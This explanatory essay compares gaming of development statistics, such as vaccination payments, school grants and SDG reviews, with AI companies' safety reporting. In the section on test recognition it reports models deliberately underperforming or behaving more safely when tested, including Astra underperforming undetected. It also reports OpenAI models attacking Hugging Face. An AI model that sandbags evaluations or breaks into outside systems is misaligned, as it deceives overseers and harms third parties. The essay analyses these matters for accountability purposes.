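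Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official coverage with household surveys. They gathered the available surveys, reanalysed the individual records where they could, and estimated a trend for each of 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. The main results were:

| | Official reports | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
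| World DTP3 coverage, 1999 | 81% | 69% |
| World DTP3 coverage, 2006 | 90% | 74% |
| Additional children vaccinated in 51 countries in Gavi's programme | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Gavi's payments | $290 million disbursed | $150 million due |

The uncertainty range for the 7.4 million is 5.7 to 9.2 million, so even its upper end is far below the official count. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six of the 51 countries overstated their increase about fourfold, ten overstated it more than twofold and 23 overstated it by less, though eight understated it. Niger and Mali officially had almost complete coverage when surveys showed it was closer to 50 per cent.

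Gavi's *Immunisation services support ISS update* disputes the size of the overpayment. Gavi instead compared the official figures with WHO and UNICEF estimates, and found a possible overpayment of $30 million to $40 million to eight countries. It objected that the study had included two countries that never received a reward, had mixed start-up grants with rewards, and had used a model to fill large gaps in the survey data. The first two are reasonable corrections to the total. But Lim and colleagues thought the WHO and UNICEF estimates that Gavi used were also too high. Despite its objections, Gavi suspended further payments while experts reviewed the evidence. It also pointed out that the study had not found any misuse of the money.

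### Incentives or poor records?

A gap between clinics' reports and surveys can arise without anyone lying. To calculate coverage, officials divide the number of children vaccinated by the number of children in the area. If a district vaccinates 90,000 children and an old census lists 100,000, it reports 90 per cent coverage, but if 120,000 children live there, the true figure is 75 per cent. Clinics may also count doses they distributed instead of doses they administered, or count the same child twice. Stephen Lim told the University of Washington that his team did not know exactly what caused the gap, but he suggested incomplete records or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets.

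Lim and colleagues found that the gap was larger when a country was in Gavi's programme, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. This suggests that the payments contributed to the gap, because constant overcounting would not make it widen when money arrives. The study also found large gaps during an earlier campaign for universal childhood vaccination, so targets may distort figures even when nobody pays per child.

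Something else could have changed in the same countries at the same time, such as a population outgrowing its census. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, addressed this by using measles vaccination as a comparison. The same health systems report both vaccines for roughly the same children, but the payments depended only on DTP3. Let $r$ be official coverage divided by survey coverage. In simplified form, the effect of the payments is

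$$ (r_{\text{DTP3, after}} - r_{\text{DTP3, before}}) - (r_{\text{measles, after}} - r_{\text{measles, before}}). $$

Suppose the ratio for DTP3 rises from 1.10 to 1.18 after the payments begin, while the ratio for measles rises from 1.10 to 1.12. An outdated census would affect both ratios, so it may explain 0.02 of the increase for DTP3, but not the other 0.06.

*Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Center for Global Development, 2014) reports that over-reporting of DTP3 vaccination in Africa rose after the payments began, while over-reporting of measles vaccination stayed constant. This difference is the strongest evidence that the incentive mattered. The Center's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* puts the effect at a 5 per cent overestimate of coverage across 41 countries.

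That is small next to the gaps in Niger and Mali, and the Center for Global Development accepts that the payments may not explain most of the discrepancies. But Gavi paid for increases, and a small error in reported coverage can be large relative to the increase. If true coverage rises from 60 to 66 per cent and officials overstate only the second figure by 5 per cent, they report 69.3 per cent. The donor then pays for an increase of 9.3 points instead of 6, which is 55 per cent too much.

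A later study seems to contradict the measles comparison. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, compared 71 surveys with official figures for 2009 to 2013. The median gap was 27 percentage points for DTP3 and between 26 and 30 for four other vaccine indicators, including measles. The DTP3 gap was not unusual in countries eligible for Gavi's support either.

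However, Dolan and MacNeil compared the gaps years after the payments began, whereas Sandefur and Glassman examined whether the DTP3 gap grew when the payments began. Gavi had also suspended the payments after the 2008 study, which may have weakened the incentive. Dolan and MacNeil probably also overestimated the gaps, because their survey figures included only vaccinations recorded on a card and some families had lost their cards.

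Surveys can also go wrong when the household members they count are not representative of the country. The United Nations University's *Did COVID-19 vaccination in Africa progress quicker than we thought* describes six experiments in sub-Saharan Africa in which correcting this shrank the gap between surveys and official COVID-19 vaccination records by 42 per cent on average. A flaw like this can make over-reporting look larger than it is, but it would explain the measles comparison only if it began to affect DTP3 figures more than measles figures after 2000.

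### Grants for each pupil

Sandefur and Glassman found a similar pattern in primary schools in an analysis of 46 surveys from 21 African countries. Several governments abolished school fees and began paying schools a grant for each pupil, which gave head teachers a reason to inflate their registers. Before the change, official enrolment was 2.4 percentage points above the survey figure, according to the Center for Global Development. Afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points.

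In Kenya, official data showed substantial growth in enrolment while surveys showed little or none. Tanzania's official figures suggested that nearly every child was enrolled, but surveys found that one in six children aged 7 to 13 was not. The Center for Global Development attributes Tanzania's over-reporting mainly to the desire for larger grants.

The difference between school and survey figures could also have an innocent explanation. Surveys often measure attendance, while schools count registrations, and free schooling makes it cheaper for parents to register a child who seldom attends. Registrations could then rise without false reporting, even if attendance did not. The vaccination study is more convincing because it uses a second vaccine for comparison.

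Sandefur and Glassman argue that governments misled donors about vaccinations, whereas schools misled their own governments about enrolment. Similarly, an AI company might mislead the public, or teams whose release dates depend on their results might mislead the company's leaders. In the second case, the chief executive could repeat a false figure in good faith, as an education minister might.

### Weak elicitation at Anthropic

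Bevan and Hood expect the extent of gaming to depend on motive and opportunity. Gavi's payments created a motive and self-reported data created an opportunity, but good evidence of distortion came only from the surveys and the measles comparison. For AI companies, the evidence of distortion is much weaker than the evidence of motive and opportunity.

Anthropic's admission in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation is evidence of opportunity. One of the omissions, not taking the best of several attempts, can matter a great deal. If a model solves a task on 30 per cent of its attempts, a test with one attempt will usually record a failure. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a good answer would succeed with probability

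$$ 1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97. $$

*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reaffirmed a promise under which a high score could have delayed one of Anthropic's models, so the company also had a motive to accept low scores. But the admission is not evidence that anyone wanted the tests to be weak. Anthropic was testing in haste at the time, which could have caused the same omissions. A forum version of the announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, said the company would back up its assessments with internal stress-testing and was asking outside experts to comment on its methods.

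A comparison like the one with measles could help distinguish haste from motive. AI companies also run tests on which a high score helps sell the model, such as coding benchmarks. If a company let its model reason at length and make many attempts on those tests, but not on tests of weapons skills, haste would be a poor explanation, especially if the difference appeared only after a threshold began to have consequences. To check this, outsiders would need the company's records of how much time and computing it spent on each test.

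### The cost of declaring a crossing

When crossing a threshold has burdensome consequences, the people who judge whether a model has crossed it have a reason to conclude that it hasn't, as Karnofsky argued about Anthropic's old policy.

Nobody has to falsify a score for this to matter, because the cost can change how much proof people demand. Let $C$ be what a company loses by declaring a crossing, $L$ what it loses if it fails to declare one that has happened, and $p$ the probability it assigns to a crossing. Declaring is in its interest if

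$$ pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}. $$

With $C = 5$ and $L = 100$, the company declares a crossing once it thinks one is more than 5 per cent likely. If stricter safeguards raise $C$ to 60, it waits until it is 60 per cent sure, even though the tests and scores are the same. The company would also bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. If the total loss to everyone were 1,000 and $C$ were still 60, someone who counted all of that loss would declare at 6 per cent.

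Companies' actions fit this argument only partly. When in doubt, Anthropic treated its threshold as crossed for biology, where its safeguards were ready, but not for AI research. OpenAI, however, restricted work on Astra while its safeguards still fell short, even though this was expensive.

One remedy is to reduce what a company must do when its model crosses a threshold, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The company then loses less by reporting a crossing honestly, but the report also achieves less. The alternative is to keep the consequences and have someone who doesn't bear them do the measuring. Commentators on Gavi's payments leaned towards this. The Center for Global Development warned against reading the vaccination study as a case against performance payments in general, and Christopher Murray, who co-wrote the study, wanted independent measurement to be a condition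 of funding.

### Choosing among test results

Honest tests can still produce a distorted finding if a company is selective about which results to believe. Take the earlier example of a model whose true level is 54 when the threshold is 50. A single test with a random error of 5 points reads below 50 about 21 per cent of the time. If the company runs three independent tests and goes by the lowest, the chance of a reading below 50 is

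$$ 1 - (1 - 0.21)^3 \approx 0.51. $$

This can happen even if nobody tries to pick the lowest score. Suppose a team believes its model is safe, so whenever a reading is 50 or more, it suspects a fault in the test and runs it again. It accepts the first reading below 50, or gives up after three tests. It again has a 51 per cent chance of ending with a reading below 50, because one low reading in three tests is enough. Checking surprising results is good practice, but it biases the outcome if the team checks only the unwelcome ones.

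| Which reading counts | Model at 54 reads below 50 | Model at 46 reads 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 21% | 21% |
| The lowest of three | 51% | 1% |
| The average of three | 8% | 8% |
| The highest of three | 1% | 51% |

The average treats overestimates and underestimates equally, which makes sense if the errors are random and equally serious. But poor elicitation lowers scores, and missing a dangerous model may be much worse than restricting a harmless one, so there is a case for giving more weight to the highest score. The arithmetic also depends on the tests being independent. If three tests all leave out step-by-step reasoning, they share a flaw, and repeating them mostly adds false confidence. A company can remove much of its discretion by stating beforehand how many tests it will run and how it will combine the results, then reporting every result.

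### Models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested. A model that recognises a test of its abilities could deliberately score low, and one that recognises a test of its behaviour could act more safely than usual. Suspicion alone doesn't distort results, since a model may note that a task looks artificial and still do its best. But it does give models an opportunity to distort them, especially if they can underperform undetected, as Astra did when testers pushed it to. It is much less clear whether models have a motive to do so in ordinary evaluations.

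Testers have to infer a model's ability mainly from what it does during the test, so a model that deliberately underperforms changes the evidence they rely on. Household surveys have no counterpart to this. A mother may forget a vaccination or give the answer she thinks the interviewer wants, but the interview does not change how many doses her child had, and the interviewer can often check a vaccination card.

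The nearest parallel to a model that behaves differently when tested is how English hospitals responded when the government measured emergency waiting times. Bevan and Hood recount doctors' reports that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the measurement period. Inspectors can avoid this by measuring in unannounced weeks. A model is harder to surprise, because the task itself may contain signs of a test.

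More tests do little to correct the resulting error. Suppose the model at 54 loses 10 points whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises every one. Its readings will average 44 however many tests the company runs, and the highest of three will be below 50 about 69 per cent of the time. If it recognises only half of the tests, at random, that figure falls to 16 per cent. Making tests harder to tell from ordinary work may therefore help more than adding tests that the model easily recognises.

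## What do governments and companies leave out?

A government or company can also leave a bad result out of its report. Suppose a government is on course to meet six of the 17 SDGs, or 35 per cent. If it reports on only 12 and omits five that it is not on course to meet, readers will see a success rate of 50 per cent, although every figure in the report is true. This is a form of *selective compliance*, which means keeping or reporting on only the convenient parts of a commitment.

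### Which goals governments report on

According to Lafortune and Sachs, who lead a UN-backed network that promotes the SDGs, 190 of the 193 UN member states have presented a Voluntary National Review. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* covers 45 reviews from that year. Of these, 44 addressed health, education and gender equality, but only 39 addressed climate change, 37 addressed responsible consumption and 33 addressed the oceans.

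Few governments skipped many whole goals, so omissions are easier to see in the targets within each goal. Governments reported least on targets concerning the environment, the representation of developing countries in international institutions, and support for the least developed countries. Richer countries would have to deliver most of the last two, much as they were meant to deliver the MDGs' global partnership.

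*Cherry‐picking the Sustainable Development Goals* (Forestier and Kim, 2020) analysed the reviews of 19 countries. Governments had adopted the 17 goals as equally important, but in practice they gave some priority. GLOBALGOALS, the researchers' project, calls this a de facto hierarchy of goals in *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020), and suggests that international organisations could counter it by funding neglected parts of national plans.

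Some of these choices are sensible. Nepal and Zambia, which both reported in 2020, have no coast. A poor coastal country may also reasonably spend its money on clinics before marine reserves. But a government can still say which goals it has set aside and why, and publish its figures for them.

Counting the goals in a review doesn't show whether a government was setting priorities or hiding failure, because a chapter on oceans could be missing for either reason. Comparing the omitted goals with the custodian agencies' data would reveal more. If governments mostly left out goals on which they were doing badly, limited budgets would be a less convincing explanation for the omissions.

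The custodians' data also limit the damage from a selective review, because the UN uses them to report on the world as a whole. The United Nations' *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* (2026) lists 36 per cent of the 139 targets with trend data as "on track or making moderate progress", a category that combines targets the world is likely to meet with ones that are merely improving. Nearly half of the 139 are advancing too slowly, and 15 per cent have fallen below their 2015 baselines (United Nations, 2026).

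The other 30 of the 169 targets have no trend data, and the UN leaves them out of the percentage. About 50 targets are making at least moderate progress, so the share of all 169 lies somewhere between

$$ \frac{50}{169} \approx 30\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{50 + 30}{169} \approx 47\%, $$

depending on how the unmeasured ones are doing.

### Rejecting the goals openly

The United States has never presented a Voluntary National Review. On 4 March 2025 it told the General Assembly that it "rejects and denounces" the SDGs (Besheer, 2025, *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena*). It was voting against a resolution to create an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence because the text reaffirmed the goals. The US representative, Edward Heartney, said the goals promoted a form of global governance that conflicted with American sovereignty. Global News' *U.S. rejects 2030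 UN goals on ending poverty, tackling climate change* describes this as one of the first times, and possibly the first, that any country has renounced the goals.

The US government kept to this position in later votes. In the UN's disarmament committee, its *Explanation of vote* distanced the country from parts of 16 resolutions because they mentioned the SDGs, gender or the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN agreement.

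The United States' rejection of the SDGs in early 2025 did more harm to the goals than a thin review would have done, but it was easier to see. From 2015 until then, the country was formally committed to the goals but reported nothing, and few people outside the UN would have noticed. It faced no penalty for failing to report or for rejecting the goals.

### Which companies kept the Seoul promise

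The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish a safety framework, most of them by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each has published:

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published one afterwards | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA |
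| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four frameworks that September, and most of the others appeared around the time of the Paris summit. A deadline seems to have helped, even without a penalty for missing it. But The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, judged that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave no company more than a B-minus and failed six.

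xAI released only a draft in February 2025. It set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final version came out in August. By then the company had removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, and had released a model, Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them.

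The six companies that published nothing may have different reasons. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and Inflection had moved away from building frontier models, so the promise applied to little of its work. Mistral still develops large models, but it may have a framework that the public can't see, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires it to give one to regulators. A framework shared only with regulators would satisfy the code but not the Seoul promise.

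Two large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the commitments, so they broke no promise by not publishing a framework. A record of kept promises would leave them out, although their models could be just as dangerous as those of companies that signed.

### Scores for the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that made eight safety promises to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator for which it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent.

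Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Far fewer had disclosed how they protected their models' weights from theft. On that promise, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it describes imply 17.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public safety information with the government.

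The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound. Several companies earned full marks because they didn't make models that produce either. They kept the promise by default, as a company keeps an if-then commitment while its models are below the threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, rated the text of each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The median score was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

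Almost none of the frameworks explain how the company would look for kinds of danger it had not already listed, and every company scored 10 per cent or less on this. Of the study's four areas, companies did worst on risk analysis and evaluation. This area includes defining how much risk a company will accept, on which every company scored below 25 per cent. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

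The newest general assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C-plus, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. No company got more than a D-plus in that area according to the table of grades, although the limit given in the accompanying text is C-minus.

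| Assessment | What it scored | Highest and lowest | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping promises to the White House | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% | Security of model weights |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | The text of company frameworks | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% | Risk analysis and evaluation |
| Future of Life Institute | Policies and practices | Anthropic C+, Mistral F | Existential safety |

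The percentages aren't comparable, because each depends on how demanding its criteria are. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether its leaders endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. A low grade may partly reflect disagreement with the institute, though these are only two of the 37 indicators.

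### What public documents don't show

Wang and colleagues count missing evidence as a failure, whereas the UN calculates its percentage only from targets that have data. Under their rule, the UN's figure would fall from 36 to 30 per cent. This rule gives companies a reason to disclose more, but it makes each score a minimum. Apple scored 13 per cent because it had published evidence for four of the 30 indicators, and it may have done much more in private. Withholding some evidence is also justified, since a detailed account of how a company guards its models would help someone trying to steal them.

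A framework's score can be too low if the company follows careful procedures that it never wrote down, or too high if the company doesn't follow the procedures in its framework. SaferAI checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was a good one, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that was set far too high.

The AI Safety Index shows how much a good relative score can miss. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in early July 2026, days before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. The experts knew of the danger, and the index advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model was widely used inside the company. But they had only public documents and OpenAI's own answers, which could not show how well the company was monitoring its research models that summer.

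### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (its name for a system card), although it had promised governments to report on its models' safety. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that the card contained little detail.

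Google's distinction makes little sense because members of the public, not just a few testers, could already use the model. The label on a release doesn't change whether a model has a dangerous ability. If a company can decide which releases count, it can delay its reporting without technically breaking its promise.

OpenAI gave a different reason when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025. It said the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier. That is a better reason, provided a stronger model from the same company has already passed the relevant tests. xAI had less of an excuse for releasing Grok 4 without a card in July 2025, because it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. It didn't publish a card until the following month.

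These delays are short by the standards of international development, where the latest world figure for children's reading dates from 2019. But an AI company may replace a model within months, and if a model is dangerous, people need to know as soon as they get access to it. If the card is published three weeks late, the company has also lost its best opportunity to respond to criticism by holding the model back.

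### Risks that left the frameworks

A company can also stop reporting on a whole category of risk. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour. OpenAI stopped tracking it in the 2025 version and said it would instead deal with it through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

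Those measures may reduce the harm, but they don't commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive its models are or to adding safeguards once they reach a stated level. The removal also follows from the new criteria, under which harm has to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation might do its damage slowly, across millions of conversations. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework, so it is possible to include the subject.

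OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. Anthropic narrowed its thresholds similarly. Its May 2025 policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the thresholds in its 2026 policy cover only chemical and biological ones. There is a reasonable case for leaving out nuclear weapons, because an attacker mainly lacks the material, which governments guard closely and a model can't supply. That argument is weaker for radiological weapons, since hospitals and factories use radioactive sources.

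As with the SDGs, the best sign of honest priority-setting is a stated reason for leaving something out. Cohere says in its framework that it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and models that copy themselves, because it considers the research on them immature. Readers can see what the company left out and dispute its explanation. In SaferAI's assessment, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for explaining their exclusions. Even OpenAI, which publishes its criteria for including a risk, did not explain why the risks it excluded fail to meet those criteria.

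### Models used only inside a company

Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one. This gap grows as companies use unreleased models for more of their own research. OpenAI told the public about Astra's possible Critical rating four weeks before releasing the model, but another company could have kept a similar finding to itself.

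California's AI safety law, SB 53, partly closes this gap. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of using models internally. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the National Law Review. The summaries aren't public, so they can include things a company would not publish, but outside researchers can't compare them with the company's public statements.

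Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law. The likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

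The definition of an incident, like the choice of an indicator, determines what goes unreported. A model's break-in at another company is a strong warning that the developer can't contain its models, but a rule based on injuries doesn't require the developer to report the break-in. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

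### What an omission costs

Governments pay no fine for missing or ignoring a development goal under the MDGs or the SDGs, and the Seoul and White House commitments carried no fines either. California's SB 53 introduced fines for AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect these fines.

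New York's RAISE Act will also require companies to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

These fines are small for the companies involved. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and the leading developers earn far more. Many violations could cost much more, but publicity and the risk of having to hand over internal documents probably matter more than the fines.

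The first allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework calls for safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

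OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but it explained it only when it released a model for which the difference mattered. The company also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. It therefore resolved two doubts, about the rule and about the model, in favour of release. It had been more cautious in biology, where it treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence.

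The Midas Project made a second allegation that September, after the release of Astra. It said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is easier to prove than a broken safeguard, because outsiders can check whether a document was published without access to the model.

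California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued the company in mid-November. His office's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

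A state has now taken an AI company to court over its safety practices, which nobody could do to a government for missing an SDG. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, and no company appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 by early December.

The threat of penalties may also make companies promise less. If a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, a vague framework is safer for it than a precise one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than a voluntary plan of the company's choice and honesty about it. The law does list subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, so a company can't leave them out, but it can still write thresholds so loose that nobody could prove it had broken them.

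## Who checks the reports?

Before anyone can fine or sue a company for a misleading safety claim, someone has to find out that the claim is misleading, and the company usually holds the evidence. Governments also hold much of the evidence about their own progress toward development goals. Donors and UN agencies have spent about forty years building ways to check that evidence, and the most useful way is to collect separate data.

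### Asking families instead of clinics

The US government started the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) in 1984 and paid for most of the central programme through its aid agency, USAID. By early 2025 the programme, which the consulting company ICF runs, had supported more than 400 surveys in about 90 countries. UNICEF has supported a similar series, the Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, since 1995. Much of what is known about child deaths, vaccination and nutrition in poor countries comes from these two programmes.

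Survey staff divide a country into small areas, usually the ones used in the latest census, and draw several hundred at random. They list every household in each chosen area and draw perhaps 25 from the list. Interviewers may not swap a remote household for one nearer the road. They question the family, copy vaccination cards, measure the children and often test blood for anaemia. The survey does not use the health ministry's records to calculate its results.

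Neighbours tend to use the same clinic, so each extra child from one area adds less information than a child from somewhere new. If there are $m$ children per area and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, the effective size of a sample of $n$ children is

$$ \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}. $$

With 6,000 children, 20 per area and $\rho = 0.1$, the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,070. If coverage is around 80 per cent, the margin of error is less than two percentage points either way. The survey would easily reveal it if a ministry overstated coverage by 15 points, but not by a single point.

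The surveys are independent of the health ministry but not of the government. A national statistics office or research institute usually does the fieldwork, with training and checks from ICF or UNICEF, and the government must agree to the survey. India's 2019–21 survey found that 19 per cent of households used no toilet, although the government had declared the countryside free of open defecation in 2019. In July 2023 the health ministry suspended K. S. James, director of the institute that ran the survey. The ministry cited irregularities in recruitment, while Indian news outlets reported that officials had been unhappy with the survey's results.

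Publishing the data partly protects against this kind of pressure. Both programmes release anonymised records of individual households, which researchers can reanalyse. The study that found Gavi had paid for too many vaccinated children relied on such records.

### When agencies overrule governments

For vaccination, WHO and UNICEF compare each country's official coverage figure with any good survey. As a rule, they keep the official figure if it is within ten percentage points of the survey's, and otherwise use the survey's. If a survey finds 80 per cent coverage, a government that reported 95 will have its figure cut to 80, but one that reported 88 may keep it. The rule avoids disputes over differences that survey error could explain, but it also leaves moderate exaggeration uncorrected.

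Many governments dislike having their figures replaced. They argue that producing official statistics is a national responsibility, and that an international agency weakens a country's statistics office by publishing a different number. They also complain that agencies overlook recent national data or apply one model to very different countries. In 2006 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked agencies not to fill gaps with estimates unless they had suitable data from the country, consulted it and explained their methods. The General Assembly adopted similar principles for the SDG indicators in 2017.

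The sharpest recent dispute was over COVID-19 deaths in India. In May 2022 WHO estimated that 4.7 million more people had died there during 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal times, nearly ten times the official count of COVID-19 deaths. The two totals measure different things, because WHO's includes people who died of other causes when hospitals were full. India objected that WHO had used a model even though the country registers deaths, and had taken some states' figures from websites and news reports. But India's registers were incomplete in several states, which is the usual reason for using a model. WHO consulted India at length, then published its estimate despite India's objections.

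No international body compares an AI company's conclusions about its models with other evidence and publishes its own.

### What happened to the DHS in 2025

In January 2025 the new US administration froze most foreign aid, and in February it terminated the DHS programme while surveys were being planned or carried out in roughly two dozen countries. ICF stopped its technical support, and researchers could no longer register for access to the archive. ICF later reopened the archive and resumed some of the interrupted surveys with bridging money from the Gates Foundation. Since then the programme has depended on short-term funding, which is enough to finish work already begun but is a poor basis for planning a survey every five years in dozens of countries. UNICEF's surveys continue, but UNICEF has also lost American funding.

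The international estimates will not go blank where surveys stop, because the statistical models can extend an old trend. Suppose a country's child mortality was 100 per 1,000 at its last survey and falling by 3 per cent a year. Eight years later, a model that simply continued the trend would put the rate at

$$ 100 \times 0.97^8 \approx 78. $$

If progress had stopped after the survey, the true rate would still be 100. The published uncertainty range would widen each year, but readers tend to quote the central figure. A ministry's claim of 78 would therefore match the international estimate.

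None of the governments that the surveys checked caused this. A single donor had paid for most of the central programme, so the checks could fail for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### An expert panel without its own data

The UN also asked independent experts to judge whether governments and donors were keeping their promises. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon launched a strategy for women's and children's health in 2010. A commission led by the president of Tanzania and the prime minister of Canada then called for an independent Expert Review Group to monitor it. Joy Phumaphi, a former health minister of Botswana, and Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, chaired the group, which reported every year from 2012 to 2015.

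The group could ask questions that surveys don't answer, such as whether donors had paid what they pledged, and it criticised donors and UN agencies as well as governments. But it collected no data of its own, and a panel that only interprets existing evidence can do little when the evidence it needs is missing. Nobody had to act on its recommendations, and its secretariat was provided by WHO, one of the agencies whose work it reviewed. A successor, the Independent Accountability Panel, started in 2016 and published its last report in 2020.

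### Anthropic's rules on outside review

Anthropic's policy provides for similar expert judgement, with better access to the evidence. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable outside researcher couldn't tell whether to agree with it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time, although that review need not be public.

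Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the review requirement is weakest when the company wrongly believes its models are below it, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that a report is heavily redacted. Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews, and it has commissioned more of them than the rule requires.

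Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. Reviewers need experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, including the ways in which such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their managers also may not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The reviewing organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to hire it.

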